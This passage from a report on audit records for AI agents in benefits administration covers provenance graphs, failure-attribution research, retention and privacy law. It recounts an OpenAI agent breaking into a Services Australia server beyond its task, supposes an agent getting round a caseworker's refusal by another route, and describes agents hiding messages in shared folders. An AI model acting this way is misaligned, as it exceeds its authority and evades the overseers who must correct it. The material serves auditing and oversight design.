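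Reversals should be new entries that point back to the original action. When the agency restarts the payment, the record needs a fresh approval, the payment system's confirmation and the date the money arrived. Editing the suspension to read "cancelled" would hide the weeks the claimant went without payment. Deng and colleagues similarly count a forbidden effect as a violation even if somebody later reverses it.

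Some effects can't be reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a team can restore its old code, but a message it has sent remains public. The housing agency can pay the missing money, but it can't withdraw the late-rent notice that the landlord sent in the meantime. The entry for a reversal should therefore list what the reversal didn't repair. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling people whether an action can be undone before they approve it, which would also improve the record of what the reviewer knew.

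Refusals need follow-up too. The same study discusses what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to its goal. If the caseworker refuses the suspension and the agent instead changes the claimant's payment date to next year, the approval log still shows that the agent obeyed the refusal. An auditor can catch the substitution only if the record links the refusal to the agent's later actions on the same claim.

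### An effect that nobody noticed

These entries are useful only if somebody compares them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to the company's later email, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

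Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament, in Australian time:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public.
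- 11 September, 2:12 pm: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check.
- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the total as 84 days, counting from the US date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83. One day hardly matters here, but it can decide whether someone meets a benefits deadline, so every entry should state its time zone.

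Nobody had approved the break-in, so no approval entry would have helped an auditor. OpenAI evidently had records from which it could find the incident in August, but in June no person or program read them and raised the alarm. In the housing case, the payment system's confirmation exposes the wrong date. Here, the receiving system did not reveal the problem, and Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the break-in.

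A record of a side effect should therefore include when the effect happened, when the operator first noticed it, and when the operator told the people affected. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted a recommendation to make such reports mandatory, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

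If the housing agency compared each day's approvals with the payment system's confirmations overnight, it would find the wrong start date on 13 March, twelve days before the claimant's payment was due. This check doesn't require searching billions of runs.

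## How far upstream should the record reach?

The overnight comparison would catch a wrong start date but not the misread payslip, because every entry from the recommendation onwards agrees with the one before it.

Suppose the agency has a flawless record of the decision agent, from the exact prompt to the payment system's confirmation. An auditor could check every field and still miss the error in the intake agent's output, because a record that starts at the prompt contains nothing to check that output against.

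The record therefore has to go back at least one step further, but there is always another step before that. The payslip came from the employer's payroll software, the limit from the contractor's rules, and the rules from a regulation. The agency needs to map these links and have a reason for where it stops following them.

### The housing payment as a graph

In an *upstream dependency graph*, each node is an item with a fixed version, and each edge links an item to something it relied on. The identifiers below are invented.

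| Item | Version or identifier | Who or what produced it | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | File P-19: 3,000 euros, two months | The claimant's employer | Outside the graph |
| Income figure: 3,000 euros for one month | Intake run 81, template of 10 March | Intake agent | Payslip |
| Limit: 2,000 euros | Bundle revision r41 | Contractor's rules agent | Contractor's policy bundle |
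| Recommendation: suspend from April | Decision run 207 | Decision agent | Income figure, limit |
| Approval | Approval 64, 12 March | Caseworker | Recommendation |
| Suspension | Payment entry 5530 | Payment tool | Approval |
| Letter | Letter 912 | Letter tool | Approval |

An auditor starts at the suspension and works upstream, checking each item against its source. The suspension matches the approval, the approval matches the recommendation, and the recommendation follows from the two figures. The limit matches revision r41. The income figure doesn't match the payslip, because the figure covers one month and the payslip covers two. This is the first mismatch, so the auditor has found the mistake in five comparisons.

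The manager can also follow the same links in the other direction, from the template of 10 March to every income figure the intake agent produced with it, and from those figures to every suspension. This produces a list of claimants to check. If another office had reused the 3,000 euro figure to refuse this claimant a childcare benefit, the graph would lead to that decision too.

### Calls, data and authority

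An arrow labelled "upstream" could mean that one program called another, that one used the other's data, or that one acted with the other's authority. Calls, data and authority often follow different paths between programs.

Suppose a scheduling program starts the intake agent at nine and the decision agent at ten. The intake agent saves its figure in the case file, and the decision agent reads it there. Neither agent called the other, so a graph of calls has no edge between them, even though data passed between them. Authority followed a different path from both the calls and the data. The caseworker, who supplied no data, authorised the suspension using a power the agency gives to staff of that grade. The contractor's agent had no power over anyone's payment, although it supplied half of the comparison.

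Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent, an add-on skill and a tool to an outside service. In their example, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses another company's skill to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not A's delegation. They note that logs written during a run usually capture the immediate executor better than the delegation behind it. Aegis, the layer that checks tool calls before they run, has this weakness too. In the housing case, an accurate entry naming the payment tool as the actor would be of almost no use to the claimant.

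One suggested measure is the share of actions for which the record contains the whole chain. But some actions depend on more than one chain. The suspension depended on an income figure and a limit from different organisations, so the auditor needs to be able to trace both.

### A vocabulary for the links

PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, already has terms for most of this. An *entity* is a thing, such as a payslip or one version of a template. An *activity* happens over a period of time, such as one run of the intake agent. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The overlap with AI vocabulary can be confusing, because the intake agent is also an agent in PROV, but each of its runs is an activity.

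| PROV relation | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| *used* | Intake run 81 used the payslip |
| *wasGeneratedBy* | The income figure came out of intake run 81 |
| *wasDerivedFrom* | The income figure derives from the payslip |
| *wasInformedBy* | Decision run 207 used something that intake run 81 produced |
| *wasAssociatedWith* | The decision agent had a role in decision run 207 |
| *wasAttributedTo* | The payslip is the employer's document |
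| *actedOnBehalfOf* | The decision agent acted for the benefits agency |

If the intake agent opened both the payslip and an old note recording a suspicion that the claimant was hiding income, the run *used* both. Under PROV, that doesn't imply that the figure *wasDerivedFrom* both, so somebody has to assert each derivation. PROV can also attach a *plan* to an association. The plan is the instructions the agent was following, so it is a natural place to record the prompt version.

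PROV is weaker at recording the order of events. Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE*, a proposal for recording agent runs as graphs, that a PROV lineage doesn't link two steps if one ran after the other but no data passed between them. An agency that wants to know both the order of the steps and what data passed between them has to record both.

### How a trace passes between organisations

Software can record the links between calls automatically. Under another W3C standard, Trace Context, the decision agent's request to the contractor carries a short header with one identifier for the whole trace and one for the calling step. The contractor's software keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step, and logs the caller's step as the parent, so anyone with both logs can join them.

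The contractor's gateway may discard the header and start a new trace, sometimes deliberately for security, so the agency should also keep the decision ID that the contractor's policy software returns with the limit. Many organisations store only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but a claimant whose run fell outside it would have no trace to consult, so the agency should store every trace that includes a consequential action. The payslip may have arrived weeks before the run, and the caseworker may approve the recommendation the next morning. These events would normally belong to separate traces, so the software has to link the traces explicitly.

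OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting traces, publishes conventions for AI systems that give common names to steps such as invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool, and to fields such as the requested and returned model names. Under the conventions, recording the text of prompts and responses is optional. In 2025 the project still labelled them as in development, so field names could change between releases. An agency that adopts the conventions should store the version its software followed, or an auditor may later search for a field under the wrong name.

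### What a trace leaves out

Suppose the trace shows that the decision agent called the rules agent and received a limit of 2,000 euros. The decision agent's prompt template might also contain an old example with the same limit, and the model might have taken the figure from there. The trace would look the same, and nobody would notice until the limit changed.

*GRADE* is an attempt to record reliance separately from execution. Its example is a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, every step has run in the right order, but the confirmation relied on a price that was no longer current. Zhao would put both kinds of link in one graph. Execution links come free with the trace. Each dependency link gets a grade for how anyone knows about it:

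- *observed*, if the trace shows the access, such as the intake run opening file P-19;
- *declared*, if extra logging records what a step read or wrote, such as a list of the fields that the agency's software put into the decision agent's prompt;
- *inferred*, if the link rests on an assumption, such as that a model used everything in its context.

Even an observed link, the best grade, records only shared access to a resource, "not proven reliance". The auditor could get closer to proof by changing the limit to 4,000 euros in a test run and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

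The broadest assumption is that each step used every earlier step. A run of *n* steps then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 15 for the six-step housing run and 4,950 for a 100-step run. Such a graph can't omit a real dependency among those steps, but it contains no information beyond the number of steps. In the six collections of agent runs that Zhao studied, the typical run had observed links for 0.1% to 1.8% of the possible pairs.

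Zhao also tested whether the dependency links help predict which runs fail. In three of the six collections, the links improved predictions compared with a simple model based only on run size, though the gain depended on the statistical method and on which tasks were sampled. In a preregistered test, Zhao then compared the real links with fake ones in which each step relied on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real links did not predict failure better than the fake ones in any collection.

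That result is bad for detecting failures from the shape of a graph, but it matters less for an audit. If the intake agent's figure were linked to another claimant's payslip, the graph would have the same shape, but the auditor would be reading the wrong document. The test used only four summaries of the shape, and two of them couldn't change under the counterfeit. A more worrying admission for auditors is that no large collection of agent runs has verified labels for what each step relied on, so nobody yet knows how often automatically recovered links are right.

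The record also needs the value as it was when the step read it. The project page for *auditable*, an open-source tool built on *GRADE* by the same researcher, gives an example in which an agent approves a $2,083.20 payment that the budget covers. Six days later, the budget has fallen below that amount. The tool repeats the decision with the new budget and reverses the payment. The reversal runs on a demonstration ledger, and reversing a real payment would need a payment system that can undo transactions.

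The saved budget figure is more useful to an auditor than the reversal, because it helps the auditor tell whether a decision was wrong when the agent made it or only became outdated later. The housing suspension was already wrong on 12 March. If the claimant's income had really been 3,000 euros a month until it fell in May, the March decision would have been right, and the agency would have needed a new one. An automatic reversal is also a consequential action, so it needs its own record.

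### Links with a legal meaning

A complete graph can still leave a legal question open. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled system. By its criterion, a record is enough to answer such a question only if it contains a *typing* and a *relation*, explicitly or in an equivalent form. The typing assigns the recorded events to the relevant legal category, and the relation is the one on which the answer depends, such as derivation, authority or validity at a certain time.

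His main example has two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room, which contains confidential information that could move a share price. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A reads the deal room and B sends a message. The information barrier has failed only if something in B's message derives from what A read.

An ordinary log records a read and a send, with times and permissions. Adding a derivation link from A's document to B's message would show that information flowed, but not that the document was legally confidential or that the trading desk was on the wrong side of the barrier. Labels alone would show a confidential source and a restricted recipient, with no connection between them. Janssen classes PROV and similar models as recording the derivation link but not the legal classifications.

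In the housing case, one such question is whether the caseworker had valid authority to suspend the payment. By his criterion, the record must show that someone had granted the authority, that it covered this kind of suspension, and that nobody had revoked it by 10:14 on 12 March. A job title copied from the staff directory in June wouldn't be enough.

The argument is nearly true by definition, like the proposition that a policy is undecidable when a required field is missing. The practical dispute is over how much must be written down in advance. A lawyer who reads B's message can often see without any label that it reveals a merger. Janssen's phrase "functionally equivalent form" allows for this, but on that reading the criterion requires less of a record that keeps the full text. Labels are most useful when there are thousands of messages and nobody can read them all.

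He has designed an experiment that could settle part of this. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would get an action log, the second a log with provenance links, and the third a record with links and legal types. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, he accepts that the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report contains no results from the experiment.

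He also says the criterion is necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have all the right labels and still be false. A label such as "confidential" is also somebody's judgement, and a court may disagree with it years later. The agency should record who assigned each label and when, and keep the underlying item so that another person can classify it again.

Derivation links also cover only instrumented channels. Janssen mentions summaries that lose their sources and people who copy information between screens. Agents could also use uninstrumented channels. If two supposedly isolated agents can both write to a shared folder, one can leave a message for the other, and a graph drawn from the declared design would have no edge between them. An auditor should therefore compare the declared graph with logs of network traffic and shared storage.

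### How well programs find the step that went wrong

An auditor can trace back through seven items in a few minutes, but a run with a hundred steps takes much longer. Researchers have been trying to automate this tracing, which they call *failure attribution*.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test, with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, experts identified the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours and marked 15% to 30% of their first answers as uncertain.

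The best method for naming the right agent used GPT-4o, read the whole log at once, and was correct in 53.5% of cases. On the automatically generated systems, it found the right step less often than random guessing would have. The best result from any method for the exact step was 14.2%. These figures are out of date because both the models and the methods are now much better.

In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps how later steps used earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their sources and effects, and chooses the decisive error. With three recent models, this method identified the right agent in 68.5% to 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7%. When the same models simply read the whole log, they identified the agent in about 62% and the step in only 15% to 18%. The improvement in finding the step therefore came mostly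 from the structured search rather than from better models. The researchers were testing their own method, but *BLADE* (2026) reports broadly similar accuracy for a different one, averaging 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step across five sets of failures.

One case in *DeFA* closely resembles the misread payslip. A browsing agent retrieved a table of films, and an assistant used it to count how many appeared in two top-ten lists. The assistant overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which the table ranked tenth, and a later step gave the answer as five instead of six. Like the human annotators, DeFA traced the error to the assistant's comparison rather than to the table, which was correct, or the later step that gave the wrong answer.

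A success rate of about 50% is still too low for deciding who is to blame in a single case. Allowing an error of up to three steps either way raises DeFA's score to about 70%, but with that margin, reading the whole log does about as well for two of the three models. The margin would also cover most of the housing run.

DeFA found the exact step in 76% to 80% of cases on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the benchmark contains cues that let a program predict some of the answers, so part of DeFA's score may come from those cues.

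Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well a step's position alone identifies the error in a failed run. For customer-service agents that failed at airline and retail tasks, a rule that always blamed the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases. Most of these agents had given up, and the labelling convention put the error at the point where they stopped. By replaying the runs, the researchers could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did hardly better than chance. On other data, several published methods keep a clear advantage over such rules, so position doesn't fully explain their accuracy.

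*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several defensible causes, and that models looked worse at finding them than they were because earlier tests accepted only one. The housing payment would have continued if the intake agent had read the pay period, if somebody had built a check on pay periods, or if the caseworker had opened the payslip. Where the record begins affects which cause gets the blame. If, two days earlier, a colleague had deleted the template's line about dividing the amount, that would also be a cause, but a program that reads only the run's trace could not identify it and would attribute the failure to the intake agent.

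The agency could reasonably use these programs to decide which steps a person should look at first. They may be more dependable over many cases than on a single one. On one system in Who&When, all three original methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. If 300 claimants complain and a program mostly points to the intake agent, the manager has a good place to start, but the program's output wouldn't be good evidence in any one claimant's appeal.

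### When the logs are gone

All these methods need a log, but sometimes an auditor has only the final text, because somebody pasted it into an email or because each company involved holds part of the trace. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to choose certain words. A trusted auditor with all the keys slides a window along the text, measures which agent's pattern fits best, and looks for the points where the pattern changes.

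In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models using only the style and content of the text assigned less than 33% correctly. The marking had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics.

An auditor can know which agent wrote a passage and still not know which agent made the mistake. In a separate test, the researchers asked programs to name the agent at fault in failures from Who&When. On marked text, accuracy was between 33% and 54%, depending on the program, when the transcript included the agents' names, and between 21.5% and 24.5% when it didn't. On unmarked text without names, accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%. The marks helped, but an auditor relying on them without names would still be wrong about three times in four.

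The method also requires every agent to mark its text as it writes. The contractor would have to set up its agent to do this and give the auditor the key, and a contractor willing to do that could probably supply a log instead. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks, and the researchers didn't test agents that forge or suppress them. In the housing case, the decisive text, "3,000 euros for one month", is too short to hold a detectable pattern. Nian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this method, agree that such recovery can't replace good logging.

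### Where to stop

Missing links are hard to recover later, so the agency has to decide in advance which ones to keep. Keeping everything upstream would mean storing the contractor's systems as well as its own, and probably the employer's payroll records. A workable rule is to trace every fact that could change the outcome back to a source that someone outside the run produced, and stop there.

The agency can't stop at the intake agent's income figure, because a model produced it during the run, but it can stop at the payslip. The contractor's answer of 2,000 euros is also a program's output, so the agency has to go on to the text of the rule and the regulation that sets the limit. The payslip could be wrong, but the claimant can take that up with her employer once she knows which document the agency used.

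Prompts and models aren't facts about the claimant, so their links can stop at the exact version. Tracing one suspension back to the model's training data would take a great deal of work, and nobody could show which training documents made the model misread the payslip.

The agency then has to choose how to hold each item:

| Upstream item | How to hold it |
|---|---|
| Payslip | Full copy in the case file, linked by a fixed identifier |
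| Limit as received, with the contractor's decision ID | Full copy |
| Text of the income rule in revision r41 | Full copy |
| Long guidance manual | Copy of the passage used, with a hash of the whole edition |
| Contractor's prompts, model path and internal steps | Right of access under the contract |
| Employer's payroll records; the model's training data | Nothing beyond the name of the employer or the model version |

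Of these, only a full copy remains usable if the contractor goes out of business or deletes its files, so the agency should hold its own copy of anything that could by itself decide the case. In the housing case, those items are short.

A hashed reference suits long documents that many decisions share, but it is of little use unless someone has a duty to keep the version it refers to.

Contractual access is the realistic choice for the contractor's prompts and logs, because the contractor may have good reasons not to hand them over for every case. The contract should name the records, require the contractor to keep them for as long as a claimant can appeal, and set a deadline for producing them. It should also require the contractor to obtain the same terms from its suppliers, including the company that runs its model, because the agency would otherwise have no contractual access to their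 records.

Even for a routine payment, the agency can record links for the whole graph and keep full copies only of the items that could change the result. This limits the expense, because a link is only a pair of identifiers and most of the expense comes from the copies. Confidentiality limits both the links the agency can record and the copies it can keep.

The agency should also test the arrangement before a claimant depends on it. Every few months, it could choose an old suspension at random, send the contractor the suspension's decision ID, and ask for the matching entry and rule. If the contractor can't find them, the agency can start keeping its own copies while other claimants still have time to appeal.

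## How much should be kept, for how long, and who may read it?

Each copy of the claimant's payslip that the agency keeps for an appeal contains her salary, her employer's name and probably her bank account number. The payslip was already in the case file, but a full record also puts it in the intake agent's prompt, the trace and perhaps the logs of the company that runs the model, so more people can read it.

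### The case against keeping everything

Benefits agencies have long had rules about who may open a case file. Prompt logs tend to start as a debugging aid, and an engineer who has no reason to see this claimant's file may come across her payslip while investigating a slow request. Retrieved files can also expose other people, since a search may return a page of a payroll report that lists twenty colleagues who never applied for benefits. A store of 100,000 payslips is also much more attractive to a thief than any single file.

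The logs contain business secrets too. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. One feared that leaked records "could help our competitors", and another feared that the cloud company storing the records would use them for its own purposes. The housing contractor would probably object for similar reasons if the agency copied the contractor's prompts.

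Anything an organisation writes down can also turn up in a lawsuit. A New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The journal had become known through a different case. A supervisor who knows about such orders may avoid writing "our caseworkers don't open the payslips" in an email, even though an auditor would find that sentence very useful.

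But deletion can also harm people. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case about police face recognition. Images of people the system didn't recognise had been deleted to protect privacy, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

### What data protection law requires

The GDPR sets no retention period in months. Under Article 5's principle of *storage limitation*, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The same article requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle known as *data minimisation*. "Adequate" matters as much as "limited" here, because a record kept for appeals is inadequate if it omits the pay period.

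The agency therefore has to state the purpose before it can set a period. If the purpose is to settle an appeal against this suspension, the agency can justify keeping the payslip, the prompt and the raw response until nobody can appeal any more. It can justify very little retention on the grounds that the records might be useful. One survey respondent believed that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records", which is close to the opposite of storage limitation.

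If claimants have a year to appeal, the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would run out halfway through that period. The agency could keep the full text until the year ends and any appeal is over, and then keep only the income figure, its period, the rule's revision and the source document's identifier for as long as it keeps the case file.

American securities firms must also base record retention on the underlying activity. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor FINRA, which oversees brokers, has set retention rules specific to AI. The existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. This view came from a panel that a technology firm assembled, but it fits how those rules are written.

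The GDPR also gives the claimant rights over the record:

- **Access (Article 15).** She can ask for a copy of her data, which should include "3,000 euros for one month". The agency may have to withhold other people's data, and it can answer properly only if it can search its logs by person.
- **Correction (Article 16).** She can have the income figure corrected. The agency should correct it in the live case file but leave the March entry alone and add a dated correction.
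- **Erasure (Article 17).** She can ask for deletion, for instance when the agency no longer needs the data. The right doesn't apply where the agency needs them for a duty under EU or national law, for an official task or for legal claims.
- **Restriction (Article 18).** If the agency no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim, she can require the agency to hold on to them.

Restriction is probably the most useful of these to someone preparing an appeal, but few claimants will have heard of it. The suspension letter should mention it and give the date on which the agency will otherwise delete the full record.

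### Four ways of holding the payslip

| Form | What an auditor can do with it two years later | What a thief gets | How the agency deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read the amount and the period, and find the mistake | Everything | It removes every copy, including backups |
| Redacted text | Find the mistake, if the period survived the redaction | The remaining details, which may still point to her | It removes every copy, including backups |
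| Encrypted text, with a separate key for each case | Everything that full text allows, while the key exists | Nothing readable without the key | It destroys the key |
| Hash | Confirm a copy that somebody else supplies | Nothing, unless the text is easy to guess | It removes the hash from every store |

Redaction works well when a person decides which details the audit needs. The agency could remove the claimant's name, address and bank account number and keep "3,000 euros, February and March". A program that masks every date would remove the two months, and the redacted payslip would then support the intake agent's reading.

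Encryption is useful where records are hard to delete, as in backups or an append-only store, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This works only if nobody has kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. Losing the key by accident also destroys the evidence. An agency that wanted to hide a mistake could destroy the key when a complaint arrived, so somebody outside the team that runs the agents should hold it.

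A hash can only show whether a file is identical to the original. Suppose the agency deletes the payslip and keeps its hash, 9f2c. If the claimant still has the file she uploaded, the auditor can hash it again, get 9f2c, and know that the agency received a payslip covering two months. If she kept only the paper and scans it again, the new file will have a different hash even though every word is the same. If nobody has the original file, the auditor can't recover the amount or the period from 9f2c.

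But hashing alone doesn't make the log anonymous, because a hash can reveal a short text that should have stayed private. Suppose the log replaces each claimant's eight-digit number with a hash. There are only 100 million possible numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes, and whoever does so can look up which number produced each entry. An income is even easier to guess, since there are only a million amounts below 10,000 euros, counting every cent. A full payslip is much harder to guess, though somebody in the employer's payroll office could probably reproduce it.

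The usual remedy is to mix a secret random value into the text before hashing it. Outsiders can't test their guesses without the secret, but auditors need it to confirm a document, so it requires the same care as an encryption key.

The agency can combine these forms by putting a hash made with such a secret into the tamper-evident chain and storing the encrypted payslip elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it destroys the encryption key and the secret. The chain can still be verified because none of its entries has changed.

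### When a court stops deletion

A lawsuit may override a retention schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and the publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the court refused to order it to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI*, a report on the dispute.

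In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, 2025). Three days later, she denied a request to reconsider (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order*, 2025). At a hearing later that month, she told OpenAI that the data wouldn't become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

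The general duty lasted until 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) describes an agreement that let OpenAI resume deleting new chats but required it to keep those it had already preserved. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under the GDPR, an American court order alone isn't a legal duty that overrides erasure, though the exception for legal claims might still have applied. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), an account by one party to the case, the remaining data covers April to September 2025, and only a small, audited legal and security team can access it.

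The order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or responses. A benefits agency could ask its model provider for the same terms and keep the only copy itself. A lawsuit against the provider then couldn't force it to keep her payslip in its logs. But the provider also couldn't look up the March request, so the agency's own record would have to be complete.

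The court then had to decide who could read the preserved chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the chats in that sample that involved the publishers' works. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample, as Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought that the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting use of the evidence protected them well enough. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That argument would be weaker for a benefits claimant, who has to submit her payslip to get her rent paid.

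OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied, masked private information, and restricted copying and printing. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction the company for what they called obstruction (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. They also claimed that OpenAI had made the data it produced unfit for analysis, according to a Russian-language report by Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*.

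OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reported on 14 August that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. The motion appears to be undecided. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that as of 2 November the court had also not ruled on the main question, whether the training was lawful.

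A *litigation hold* is an instruction to stop normal deletion of material that a dispute may need. The housing agency can plan for much narrower holds than the May order. For one appeal, the hold would cover the claimant's payslip, the prompts and responses in her run, the template version, the approval and the contractor's entry for the limit. The agency has to tell the contractor too, because the contractor deletes on its own schedule. If each case has its own encryption key, the agency's part of the hold mostly means keeping one key. A hold on every case with a two-month payslip makes sense only once somebody suspects that the misreading is systematic. Every hold should have an owner and a review date, or the material will end up being kept permanently.

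### What record-keeping does to staff

These records also contain caseworkers' names, their decisions and how long each decision took. Chappidi and colleagues use the term *accountability capture* for the way an organisation's work changes to suit the records it has to produce. They recruited their respondents from 21 countries through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience.

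Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. Twenty-two respondents said employees had changed their behaviour, often for the better. One described colleagues becoming more careful about recording customers' details. But 23 respondents had seen employees try to resist or evade the record-keeping.

The evidence for falsified records is weaker than the summary by Brandes suggests. The study lists adjusting and falsifying records among the things staff may do, but gives no count. Only one respondent described staff altering records in bulk around an audit, and said they did it to meet their performance targets. That's enough to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. A dated checkpoint held outside the agency would expose bulk changes like these.

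Other reactions don't show up in a log. Suppose a caseworker doubts a payslip, but clicking "ask for more information" lowers her daily count. She might phone a colleague instead, and the record would show an approval with no sign of her doubt. This is more likely when managers use the same records to rate staff. 47% of respondents reported that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling".

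Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict using such records to monitor workers. The agency could rule that managers may open the approval timings for an appeal or an audit, but not for a monthly ranking. The planted payslips that would test whether caseworkers read the files are harder to fit into that rule because they produce a score for each person. Reporting the results by team would reduce the pressure on individual caseworkers, but the agency would learn less about whether it can rely on any one caseworker's approvals.

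### What the storage costs

Suppose the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, keeps each record for five years, and pays 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage. An agency should replace these assumptions with its own figures. A record with the prompts, responses, settings and approvals takes up 200 kB, a scanned payslip 2 MB, and the agency's guidance manual 10 MB.

| What the agency keeps | Added per year | Held after five years | Monthly cost by then |
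|---|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 20 GB | 100 GB | 2 euros |
| The record and a copy of the payslip | 220 GB | 1.1 TB | 22 euros |
| The same, with the manual copied into every record | 1,220 GB | 6.1 TB | 122 euros |
| The record and the payslip, with each monthly edition of the manual stored once | 220 GB | 1.1 TB | 22 euros |

Copying upstream material makes the store up to 61 times larger, nearly all of it from saving the same manual 100,000 times. Storing each of the manual's twelve editions once takes only 120 MB a year. Even the most wasteful version is cheap for an agency of this size, since keeping three copies of everything would cost 366 euros a month.

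Staff time is probably the larger expense. If one decision in a thousand leads to a request for the record, and finding, checking and redacting it takes three hours, the agency spends 300 hours a year. At 40 euros an hour, this comes to 12,000 euros, compared with less than 1,500 for the most wasteful storage.

The estimate changes if the records aren't mostly text. Chappidi and colleagues cite work on mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. At 1 GB per decision, the agency would hold 500 TB after five years and pay 10,000 euros a month.

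### Everything, a sample, or more for higher stakes

Recording everything is the simplest rule and the best one for the claimant, because nobody has to guess which case will go wrong. It also creates the largest store of personal data, most of which nobody will read.

A random sample is good for measuring how well the system performs overall. If the agency keeps full records for a random 5% of its decisions, it will have 5,000 a year. If the intake agent misreads 2% of payslips, a careful review of those 5,000 should usually give a figure within 0.4 percentage points of the true one. But if 300 people complain, only about 15 of them will have a full record, and an accurate error rate won't help the other 285.

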